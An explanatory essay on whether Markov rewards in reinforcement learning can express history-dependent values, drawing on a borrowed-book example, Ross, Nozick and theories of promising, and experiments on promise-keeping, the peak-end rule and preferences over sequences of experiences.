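# History-dependent values and the expressive limits of Markov reward

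## What does it mean for a value to depend on history?

A value depends on history when the worth of an act or outcome depends on how the situation came about, not only on the situation itself. Many everyday moral values are like this, such as caring whether someone made a promise, who took what from whom, and whether a harm was an accident. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards, usually represents a goal with rewards that each depend only on the latest step. Whether such rewards can capture history-dependent values is partly a philosophical and psychological question and partly a mathematical one.

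Ann has a book that came from Ben, who is now at her door, and she can hand it over or keep it. If she borrowed the book and promised to return it, handing it over is better. If Ben gave it to her, keeping it is better, since returning a gift is odd and may well hurt him. The book is on the same shelf and the same two people are at the door in both cases, so which action is better depends on how Ann got the book.

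### The borrowed book as a decision process

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent, here Ann, interacts with an environment in separate steps. At each step she faces a *state*, which is the model's record of the present situation, and chooses an *action*. In this example, the state records only whether Ben or Ann has the book. While Ben has it, Ann can take it on a promise to return it or accept it as a gift. Once she has it, she can hand it over or keep it. A *history*, sometimes called a "trajectory" or "run", is the whole sequence of states and actions so far. Ann can get the book in two ways and then do either of two things with it, so there are four possible histories.

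A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model in which each step yields a reward and the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The book story meets the condition on states, because where the book will be tomorrow depends on where it is today and what Ann does with it, not on how she got it.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the textbook it assigns to each state a probability for each action, so Ann's policy has to treat the borrowed book and the given book alike. She returns gifts if she always hands the book over, breaks promises if she always keeps it, and gets each case wrong half the time if she tosses a coin. A policy that may depend on the whole history can get both cases right, but Ann needs a goal that gives her a reason to follow it.

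Rewards supply the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a history, usually with later rewards weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 two steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

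A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and the next state. A *history-dependent reward*, also called "non-Markovian", may depend on everything that came before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give several reasons for studying Markov rewards. They are standard in the field and match the way economists or biologists put a number on the immediate worth of something. Rewards over whole histories are also hard to learn, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent with two actions at each step can produce more than a million different action sequences in twenty steps. Markov rewards also suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

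### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a statement Sutton made in 2004. Sutton and Barto's textbook defends the hypothesis mainly by example. A robot learns to walk when its reward is proportional to its forward motion. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

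In each of these examples, it is easy to say from the present position what would count as doing well from here on. Sutton has applied the same outlook to ethics. The Varsity, in *can artificial intelligence replicate human decision making* (2023), quotes him as saying at a conference that good and evil "are about the sum of upcoming reward", a view he described as hedonism with foresight. The philosopher Julia Haas, speaking in the same session, thought the hypothesis should not completely guide a theory of ethics but could help explain how people come to perceive things as right or wrong. Ann's promise is a difficulty for the forward-looking view because the promise was made in the past.

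Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no single Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk. Their reasons for rejecting the hypothesis have little to do with the past.

### The contradiction

Suppose that Ann's first step yields a reward of *x* if she takes the book on a promise and *y* if she accepts it as a gift. The two numbers may differ, since the actions differ. Her second step yields r(hand over) or r(keep), and there the story ends. The four histories then have these returns:

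| How Ann got the book | What she does | Return | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | hands it over | x + γ·r(hand over) | better |
| Promise | keeps it | x + γ·r(keep) | worse |
| Gift | hands it over | y + γ·r(hand over) | worse |
| Gift | keeps it | y + γ·r(keep) | better |

The number *x* stands in both promise rows and *y* in both gift rows, so neither has any bearing on which option wins. The discount factor multiplies both options alike and drops out too, as long as it is above zero. What remains is:

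- after the promise: r(hand over) > r(keep)
- after the gift: r(keep) > r(hand over)

No two numbers satisfy both lines. Equal numbers fail because they would make Ann indifferent in both cases, and indifference is wrong in each.

Once Ann has the book, the rewards she can still collect depend on that state and on what she does next, so the best total she can reach from there is the same whichever way the book arrived. Penalizing or rewarding her for making promises doesn't help, because it changes only *x*, and making the story longer doesn't help either.

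A more appealing repair is to penalize states in which Ben is angry, since he will be angry if Ann breaks her promise. The state must then record Ben's mood as well as the book's location, and the model must make his mood depend on what Ann promised. The penalty also changes the reason for returning the book. If Ben had forgotten the loan, he would not be angry and there would be no penalty, but most people would say that Ann should still return the book.

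### What "cannot express" means

A reward *expresses* a task when it ranks policies or histories exactly as the task does. This follows Abel and colleagues, who require that the returns a reward produces in a given environment meet every constraint the task sets. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself, since very different numbers can represent the same preferences. A reward of 1 for handing over the book and 0 for keeping it gets Ann's promise right and Ben's gift wrong, so it does not express the ordinary judgement about the book. Changing the 1 to 1,000 would not help, because the ranking would stay the same.

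Saying that a Markov reward *cannot* express a task means that no assignment of numbers to the steps, over the given states, yields the right ranking. This is a stronger claim than that good rewards are hard to write down, because better design cannot help when no suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues proved that such tasks occur well beyond examples about promises.

The words "over the given states" matter just as much, because the contradiction disappears if we split the state "book with Ann" into "with Ann, promised" and "with Ann, given". A reward of 1 for handing the book over in the first state and for keeping it in the second, and 0 otherwise, then gives the right ranking. Sutton and Barto would probably say that the smaller model had the wrong states. They treat the Markov condition as a requirement that the state include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future,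 and they count rewards as part of that future. The book's location is enough to predict where the book goes, but not to determine what Ann ought to do with it.

So the borrowed book does not refute the reward hypothesis, which requires a numerical reward but does not restrict the information used to compute it. Bowling and colleagues point out that if preferences over histories obey the usual axioms of rational choice, one can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. This works for the book, but in general it requires a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent may not have. Whether history can be included in the state therefore depends on the agent's resources as well as on logic.

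Whether a value depends on history is always relative to how the state is defined. A value depends on history if there are two histories of the same length, ending in the same state, where the same continuation adds more value after one than after the other. This definition covers feelings as well as obligations. For example, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assigns a separate set of preferences to each history, so the same plan can be compared after a traumatic past and after an elating one.

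### Four ways to depend on the past

Values can depend on a past event, on the order of events, on an amount that has built up, or on what went on in someone's mind. These four kinds of dependence often occur together, but they differ in what is needed to keep track of them.

The borrowed book is a case of dependence on a past event, and so is a second-hand bicycle whose buyer learns that the seller had stolen it. The bicycle rides as well as it did the day before, but the buyer now has a reason to give it up. Cases like this require remembering only a single yes or no, whether the event happened.

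A value can depend on the order in which the same events occur. Suppose a man insults a colleague in the morning and apologises in the afternoon. Had he apologised first and insulted his colleague afterwards, the apology would have been worthless, or even part of the insult. Suppose also that the state records neither remark, and that the insult has a reward of *b* and the apology a reward of *a*. The insult followed by the apology has a return of b + γa, and the reverse order has a return of a + γb. Without discounting (γ = 1), the two returns are equal. Discounting (γ < 1) can make the return depend on order, but the insult followed by the apology has the higher return only if *b* is greater than *a*, which means rewarding insults more highly than apologies.

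Accumulated amounts matter when two friends take turns paying for dinner. Letting the other one pay tonight is fine if the bills have been roughly even, but it is taking advantage of him if he has paid the last nine. No single dinner makes the difference, so a yes-or-no memory is not enough and someone has to keep a running count. Abel and Ho mention recent work on related goals, in which the agent tries to keep a total within a given range.

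The mind is the hardest of the four to record. Suppose a woman doesn't call her brother on his birthday. She may have forgotten, or she may have remembered and decided not to call, which her brother would mind far more. Even a full record of outward events wouldn't distinguish these two histories. The formalism can represent the difference, though. Sutton and Barto allow states that are entirely mental, such as being unsure where an object is, and actions that control what an agent thinks about, so "decided not to call" can be an entry in a history like any other.

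It then matters who computes the reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it. In the designer's case, the reward depends on what the designer observes, so a designer who can observe only the phone has no basis for treating the two silences differently.

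## Why do promises and rights depend on the past?

Ann has a duty to return Ben's book only because she promised to. Philosophers disagree about whether such past events matter in themselves or only through the traces they leave, such as what Ben now expects. If only the traces matter, a reward can be based on a detailed enough description of the present, but the model needs a memory if the event matters even when it has left no trace.

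### Ross's backward-looking duties

W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, observed that an ordinary person who keeps a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". He was arguing against G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is always the one that produces the most good, a form of what philosophers now call *consequentialism*. Ross thought this view left out most of what connects people. Others may benefit from our acts, but they may also be our creditors, our friends or people we have made promises to.

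Three of the duties on Ross's list rest on past acts. Duties of fidelity come from promises, including implicit ones, such as the promise not to lie that people make by entering into a conversation. Duties of reparation come from our own earlier wrongs, and duties of gratitude from what others have done for us. The remaining duties of justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others mostly concern the present and future. Justice is a partial exception, because Ross meant by it that happiness should match merit, and merit surely depends on what people have done.

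Ross called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh it. He would break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, though he thought he would then owe the other person something to make up for it.

To argue that promises matter apart from the good they produce, Ross supposed that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while some other act would produce 1,001 units for someone else, with all other effects equal. He denied that one ought to break the promise for the extra unit. He said the same when the other act would benefit the person who had received the promise, so his judgment can't be explained by who benefits.

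A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, can reply that the other effects are never equal. Keeping a promise adds a little to people's trust in one another, say *x*, and breaking it takes away *y*. Keeping the promise then produces 1,000 + x and breaking it produces 1,001 − y, so keeping it is better whenever x + y is greater than 1. Ross answered by raising the value of breaking the promise, before subtracting the lost trust, to 1,000 + x + y + z, where *z* is any positive amount, however small. Breaking the promise is then better by exactly *z*, so the utilitarian has to recommend it. Ross doubted that anyone thinks about promises in this way. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. The duty seems to remain even though nobody else's trust is at stake.

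How much this proves depends on how far one trusts such convictions. A utilitarian could say that we learn to keep promises because doing so is usually useful, and that the habit persists in unusual cases where it isn't. Ross had considered giving up his conviction for the sake of a theory but found that he couldn't. He regarded the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science. On that view, the burden of proof falls on a theory that conflicts with them.

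One of Ross's examples is a promise to return a book to a friend. He thought the duty was to get the book into the friend's hands, not merely to post it. If the parcel goes missing, the sender has not kept the promise, however careful he was. So the duty comes from a past promise, but whether the sender fulfils it depends on whether the book arrives.

### Nozick on how people come to own things

Robert Nozick made a similar point about property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished *end-state* principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on who has how much, from *historical* principles, under which it depends on how people came to have it. Suppose two villages have the same distribution of wealth, but the rich man in one sold good shoes and the rich man in the other robbed his neighbours. Under an end-state principle, the two distributions are equally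 just. Nozick's own view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls a "historical entitlement doctrine", is that a holding is just if the owner acquired it fairly from nature or received it by voluntary transfer from someone who held it justly. Otherwise, the injustice has to be put right.

Nozick's best-known argument concerns the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with whatever distribution of money you think is just, perhaps equal shares. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket. A million people come to see him that season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The fans had a right to their money and chose to spend it this way, and everyone else still has what they had before. If the new distribution is just, justice can't require equal shares or any other fixed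 pattern. Nozick concluded that a state could preserve a pattern only by constantly interfering with what people choose to do with their money.

Nozick assumes that a just share comes with the right to give it away on any terms. An egalitarian can reject this and say that the fans' shares were theirs to spend but always subject to tax. The philosopher G. A. Cohen added that fans might refuse the deal if they thought about the power that great wealth would give Chamberlain over others, including children not yet born. These objections count against Nozick's conclusion about the state, but not against the more modest claim that how a distribution came about can matter. Someone who wants to tax Chamberlain heavily can still agree that he didn't steal his money.

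A state that lists only how much money each person has omits the information required to apply a historical principle, which in the worst case is the whole chain of owners. Land registers make this manageable by summarizing the history of ownership in a short, current record.

### Why not violate one right to protect five?

Nozick also thought that rights limit what one may do, rather than being goals to promote. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nozick on Rights* illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can stop a riot that will kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent man. If respect for rights were a goal, he should execute the man, since one violation is better than ten. Nozick rejected this view, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", and held that rights are *side constraints*, which rule out the execution whatever good it would do. According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy,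 State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, his reason is that no larger social person gains from the sacrifice. There are only separate people, and the man who dies gets nothing in return.

Rights often depend on the past. Riding off on a bicycle is theft or ordinary use depending on who bought it, and a surgeon's cut is treatment or assault depending on whether the patient agreed. Side constraints raise a further difficulty. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) asks how it can be wrong to do a morally objectionable act when that is the only way to prevent five others just like it. Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*, deontology being the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

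Scheffler traced the paradox to an idea about rationality that nearly everyone uses. If you want something to happen less often, then other things being equal you should choose the option that makes it happen less often. The philosopher Philippa Foot had replied that "a better state of affairs" has no clear meaning when the way to reach it is an injustice. Scheffler thought the puzzle survives without that phrase, because we can count the violations.

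The most common reply is that constraints are *agent-relative*. They give each person the aim of not killing anyone herself, rather than the aim of minimizing killings overall. McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, apply the same idea to promises. I ought to keep my promise even if breaking it would lead other people to keep more of theirs. They also warn against defending constraints by appeal to a special value, such as respect for persons, because a consequentialist can accept that value and ask why we shouldn't disrespect one person to stop two others from being disrespected. In their view, the defender has to deny that what is right always depends on how much value an act produces, and accept some duties as basic. They add that consequentialists also start from something they can't justify further.

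Scheffler doubted that agent-relative aims could fully explain deontological constraints. Deontologists do not think murder is bad only from the murderer's point of view. If they did, it would be hard to explain why someone who would profit from a murder shouldn't commit it. But if the duty not to murder gets its force from murder being bad from everyone's point of view, it is strange that the duty should forbid a murder that would prevent more murders. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) discusses a related complaint, that someone who refuses to kill one person to save five cares too much about keeping her own hands clean. In *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, Steuwer tries to avoid this complaint by focusing on the relation between the agent and the person she would harm.

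The agent-relative reply faces a harder case when all the killings would be the agent's own. Suppose a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people, regrets it, and can now stop it only by pushing a bystander onto it. If we give him a penalty of 1 for each person he kills, his penalty is 1 if he pushes and 5 if he holds back, so he should push to minimise it. The penalties would be the same if we counted killings by anyone. Yet most people who accept constraints would say that he may not push the bystander.

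*The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* therefore defends constraints that are relative to time as well as to the agent, so what matters is that I do not kill *now*. This gives the right answer about the bomb. But it also makes the agent's aim change from day to day, so a series of choices that each look right at the time can leave him with five violations instead of one. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* contends that ordinary requirements of consistent choice give us a duty to commit the smaller number. The dispute is partly about whether a person at different times should act as a single planner, a question that also arises for people who no longer want to carry out their own plans.

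Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel appeal instead to the victim's status. If morality permitted killing one person to prevent five murders, everyone would be someone others may sometimes kill for the greater good. If morality forbids it, everyone is *inviolable* in this respect, including the five. Their murderers wrong them terribly, but morality never permitted anyone to kill them. Refusing to kill the one therefore reflects a status that all six people share.

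This status may not be the one that matters most. The five might reasonably prefer a morality that gave them a stronger claim to rescue. McNaughton and Rawling accept constraints but reject this way of justifying them. They point out that even if it would be good for people to be inviolable, it doesn't follow that they are. They also ask what happens if a morality of inviolability leads to many more violations, since weighing the good of inviolability against those violations would conflict with the idea of a constraint. Bruns (2021) defends an account of this kind in a doctoral thesis, but acknowledges a remaining difficulty, which is that when several people face death, it can seem wrong to be concerned with anything other than how many die.

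### What makes a promise binding?

Everyone has a right not to be killed, but Ben has a right to the book only because Ann gave him that right. The main theories of promising disagree about how she did this, and it helps to ask what each one implies if Ben forgets the loan.

On the simplest account, a promise matters because it creates expectations. Ben plans to have the book back, and Ann would harm or disappoint him by keeping it. The promise matters only because it caused his present state of mind. Under this account, if he has forgotten the promise, she has no duty to him to keep it, and if he mistakenly expects a book that she never promised, she seems to have as much reason to give it to him as if she had promised it.

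Thomas Scanlon's *assurance* account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) also involves expectations, but how they arose matters. Ann must have deliberately led Ben to rely on her, knowing that he wanted to be sure, and he must have understood this. A belief he picked up from a neighbour doesn't count. The account has trouble with promises that nobody believes. If a friend who has never repaid a loan promises to repay this one, you may feel no assurance, but he still ought to pay. The account may also be circular, since Ben may feel sure mainly because he thinks the promise already binds Ann.

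John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared promising to a game with rules. On this *practice* account, when Ann says "I promise" to Ben, she uses a social practice that benefits her, and it would be unfair to ignore its rules when they become inconvenient. Her past act matters even if Ben has forgotten it, but only because a fair practice attaches consequences to it. Critics object that Ann wrongs Ben, not everyone who takes part in the practice. Two strangers with no shared customs also seem able to bind themselves to each other.

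Joseph Raz and David Owens give the past act the most direct role. For Raz, promising is using a power to obligate oneself by communicating the intention to do so. Owens, in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), argues that people have an interest in *authority* over what others do. By promising, Ann gives Ben the right to decide whether she returns the book. Even if he forgets, she remains obligated unless he releases her. One difficulty with this account is that the power can look mysterious. David Hume compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. Owens appeals to an interest in authority partly to explain what the power is good for.

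So on the expectation account, a model's state could leave out the promise as long as it included what Ben now expects. On the practice and authority accounts, the state would need to record the promise and any release from it. On Scanlon's account, it would need to record both the expectation and where it came from.

### Do people keep promises for their own sake?

In an experiment reported in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had one player decide whether to trust another, who could send a message beforehand and often used it to promise to be trustworthy. Messages made people more trustworthy and raised their beliefs about how much the other player expected of them. Those who thought the other player expected more were also more likely to be trustworthy. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting down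 other people's expectations.

Everyone who made a promise also raised an expectation, so the experiment couldn't separate the two. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) separated them by switching partners. He had 192 students in Jena play eight rounds, each with a new partner. Pairs first exchanged short messages without knowing which of them would make the decision. A random draw then chose the "dictator". The dictator could keep 14 euros and leave the other with nothing, or choose "Roll", which gave the dictator 10 euros and the other a five-in-six chance of 12. About 79 percent of the messages contained a promise to choose Roll.

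Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the dictators a new recipient from another pair. He told the dictators about the switch but not the recipients. A dictator with a new partner could read that person's earlier conversation, and in 96 percent of cases did. A switched recipient might therefore be expecting 12 euros because of a promise that someone else had made. The results for dictators who had themselves promised to choose Roll were:

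| Recipient | How strongly dictators thought the recipient expected Roll (0 to 1) | Dictators who chose Roll |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A stranger to whom someone else had promised it | 0.76 | 54% |
| A stranger who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Expectations are nearly the same in the top two rows, but the share choosing Roll falls by 19 percentage points from the first to the second. In the bottom two rows, expectations differ significantly but behaviour hardly changes. The top two rows resemble the case of the borrowed book, since the payoffs and the recipient's hopes are much alike and the main difference is who made the promise. The results also fit the agent-relative picture, because the dictators kept their own promises more readily than other people's.

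Vanberg's main tests rest on only six independent observations, one per session, because players in the same session affect one another. The expectations in the top two rows differ slightly, but the difference is not statistically significant. In his regressions, the promise still mattered after he controlled for beliefs, but beliefs were also a strong predictor. The link with beliefs could reflect guilt, or people's tendency to assume that others can guess what they will do. Both players usually promised before they knew who would decide, so they were arguably keeping an agreement rather than a one-sided promise.

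When Vanberg left the pairs together, he reproduced the earlier effect of communication. The share choosing Roll rose from 51 percent without messages to 74 percent with them, and the average belief about the other's expectations rose from 0.45 to 0.92. Later experiments on expectations had mixed results. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues, in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), told players what their partners actually expected and found that this had almost no relation to how generous the players were. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer, in *Promises and Expectations* (2017), varied the expectations of people who had received promises and found that promisors responded to them. People may well care about others' expectations mainly when they have raised those expectations by making a promise. If so, predicting what they will do requires a record of both the promise and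 the expectation.

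## Does the order of good and bad experiences matter?

Promises and rights concern what people owe one another, but the past may also matter to how well things go for one person. On a two-week holiday with one week of rain and one of sun, most people would rather have the rain first. If that order really is better, and not just nicer to look back on, then the value of a sunny week depends on what came before it.

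### Adding up moments

Value is *temporally separable* if we can value each moment of a sequence on its own and add up the results, perhaps giving some moments more weight than others:

V = w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + … + wₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ is what happens at the first moment, u(x₁) is how good that is, and w₁ is its weight. The return in reinforcement learning is a sum of this kind, weighted by powers of the discount factor.

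If value is separable, the past doesn't affect how much the next moment adds, for the same reason that *x* dropped out when Ann was deciding whether to return the book. If yesterday was *p* and today could be *a* or *b*, w₁u(p) appears in both totals and cancels, so the difference between them is w₂[u(a) − u(b)] whatever yesterday was like. Order can still matter through the weights, as it did for the insult and the apology. But if earlier moments weigh more, the best day should always come first and the worst last.

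Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, identified when episodes can be ranked by adding up their moments. They started with *instant utility*, how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, with zero as neutral, and put three conditions on the value of a whole episode. Adding a neutral stretch must not change it, making a moment feel better must never lower it, and replacing one part with a better part must always raise it, whatever comes before or after. Given a technical assumption about continuity, they proved that an evaluation meets these conditions exactly when it ranks episodes by the total over time of instant utility, or of some function of it that is zero at neutral and never falls as the feeling improves.

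Order then doesn't matter, only how long the person spends at each level. An hour of pain followed by a neutral hour is as bad as the hour of pain alone, and so is a neutral hour followed by the pain. The pain therefore counts the same whether it comes early or late.

The theory depends most on the third condition, which is plausible only if instant utility already includes everything the past does to the present. Someone who played tennis all morning may prefer an afternoon with a book to a strenuous walk, while someone who sat at a computer may prefer the walk, so activities are not separable. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that feelings can be, because the tennis player's tiredness already affects how the walk feels. This resembles putting the promise into Ann's state. They also limit the theory to cases where we have already decided that how people feel is what counts.

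### Remembering pain

Suppose a patient rates her pain from 0 to 10 every minute. One procedure gives the ratings 8, 8 and another gives 8, 8, 5. The second adds a minute of milder pain, so it is worse if we add up the ratings. But people's memories often follow the *peak-end rule*, under which an episode seems about as bad as the average of its worst moment and its last.

| Pain, minute by minute | Sum | Average of peak and end |
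|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 5 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 9 | 5 |

The extra minute adds 5 to the sum whether the earlier pain was severe or mild. Under the peak-end rule, the same minute makes the severe episode seem better by 1.5 and the mild one seem worse by 3. So the rule depends on history, but only on the worst pain so far and the latest pain.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested the prediction on 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students found less painful but still painful. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial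 and could choose which of the first two to repeat, and 22 of them chose the long one, even though the short one involved less pain in total.

Differences between students also fit the rule. Of the 21 students whose ratings fell by at least two points (on a scale from 0 to 14) while the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so the two trials ended about equally badly for them, and 6 of them chose the short one. In a second group of 37 students, who did not rate their pain during the trials, 24 chose the long trial.

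Kahneman and colleagues called the choice a mistake. The students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false, and none mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Most knew it had lasted longer but didn't take this into account, a tendency known as *duration neglect*. When experimenters instead described a long and a short trial and let people compare them directly, almost everyone picked the short one.

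The same pattern appears in hospitals. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every minute. Their later rating of the whole procedure correlated 0.67 with the average of their peak pain and their pain at the end, but only 0.03 with the procedure's duration, even though durations ranged from 4 minutes to more than an hour.

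In a later trial, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The second group had less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and was statistically significant only after adjusting for the patients' medical histories and findings.

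The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that peaks and ends are special. The plain average also ignores duration and ranks pain ratings of 8, 8, 5 (average 7) as better than 8, 8, so the cold-water result fits both rules. In the randomised trial, average pain correlated more strongly with later ratings (0.56) than the peak (0.44) or the end (0.33) did. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect, but the overall average predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end.

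Outside the laboratory, the results depend more on the setting. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, asked 1,889 people several times a day for four weeks how they felt. Peaks and ends influenced people's later reports of their well-being even after the researchers controlled for the average, but the size of the effect depended on the wording of the question. Earlier work had suggested that a good gift followed by a lesser one pleases people less than the good gift alone, but *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports no such effect in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The effect on memory may also fade, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites work that places the change between three and seven weeks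 after the event.

Given these findings, Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether doctors should prolong a procedure, causing more pain, because the patient will then judge it less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, thought that the experiments posed no serious ethical dilemma. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, objects to doing it secretly, since patients would probably care a great deal about the decision, but telling them might spoil the effect. A better memory can be worth having, and it may lead a patient to return for a test that saves her life. A defender of the sum can count these benefits when they occur and still hold that the longer procedure involved more pain.

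### Choosing the order in advance

People may care about the order of experiences even when they are planning ahead and have nothing to misremember. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students to choose between free dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80 percent of those wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one for each month, 57 percent put the French one last. Wanting the French dinner sooner implies a greater weight on the earlier month, while putting it last implies a greater weight on the later one, so no fixed set of weights fits both choices.

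The spacing of events mattered too. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. Ninety percent put the aunt first when the weekends were consecutive, but only 52 percent did when they were 26 weeks apart. People seem to care about improvement mainly when they see the events as one sequence.

Another of their surveys tests separability directly. In it, 51 museum visitors planned five Saturday nights, all at home except for one French dinner, and 88 percent put the dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When the plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51 percent put the French dinner on the first Saturday, so at least 20 of the 51 visitors must have switched from the third Saturday to the first. Under separability, the lobster dinner should not affect the choice, because it is the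 same in both plans.

Loewenstein and Prelec explained such choices by two motives, a liking for improvement and a liking for spreading good things out. At each point in a sequence, take the total that an even spread would have reached by then and subtract the total actually reached. The result, *d*, is positive when better things are still to come. The value of the sequence is then

V = Σu + βΣd + σΣ|d|

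where a positive β favours improvement and a negative σ penalises unevenness. For a three-week version, let a night at home be worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2. Without the lobster, having the French dinner in the first week gives 0.70 and in the second 0.87. With the lobster in the third week, the order reverses, to 2.9 and 2.8. What a dinner contributes depends on the rest of the sequence, including the part still to come.

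Adding up the utility of each moment can account for part of people's preference for experiences that improve over time. People enjoy looking forward to a good dinner, dread an unpleasant visit, and compare each experience with the one before. These feelings occur at particular times, so an accurate record of instant utility would include them. It is harder to say whether order still matters once the total includes all such feelings.

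### Does the shape of a life matter in itself?

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to judge the life of a fictional woman who died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. In one version she was extremely happy until she died. In another she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest. People rated the longer life as less desirable, and whether she had lived about 30 years or about 60 made little difference. Adding five less miserable years to a miserable life, however, improved its ratings. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman recalls expecting the preference for the shorter happy life to disappear when the same people judged both versions, but it didn't. In this respect it differs from the preference for the longer cold-water trial.

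Some philosophers think that judgements about the course of a life can be correct. Michael Slote, in *Goods and Virtues* (1983), compared two politicians who hold the same office and do equal good in it. One succeeds young, loses power and never regains it, while the other comes to power late, after years of failure. Slote thought the second was more fortunate. A weighted sum can match this judgement by giving more weight to later years.

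David Velleman went further in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), arguing that no sum of momentary well-being, weighted or not, gives the value of a life. Suppose a couple have ten unhappy years of marriage. In one story they divorce and each finds happiness with someone new. In the other they learn from their troubles and become equally happy together. Velleman thought the second story better because the bad years were not wasted. Since both stories have the same upward slope, he attributed the difference to how the later events are connected to the earlier ones.

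Fred Feldman, a hedonist, replied in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) that people whose lives are improving usually take pleasure in the improvement, and people in decline are usually pained by it. Two lives that look equal on a graph are therefore unequal once we count these pleasures and pains. Dale Dorsey, in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), attributed the appeal of rising lives largely to the success of long-term projects, which tends to come late. On both accounts, a rising shape is a sign of something else that is good. One way to test them is to imagine someone who lives through ten unconnected days and forgets each one overnight. It is hard to see why having the good days at the end would be better for him.

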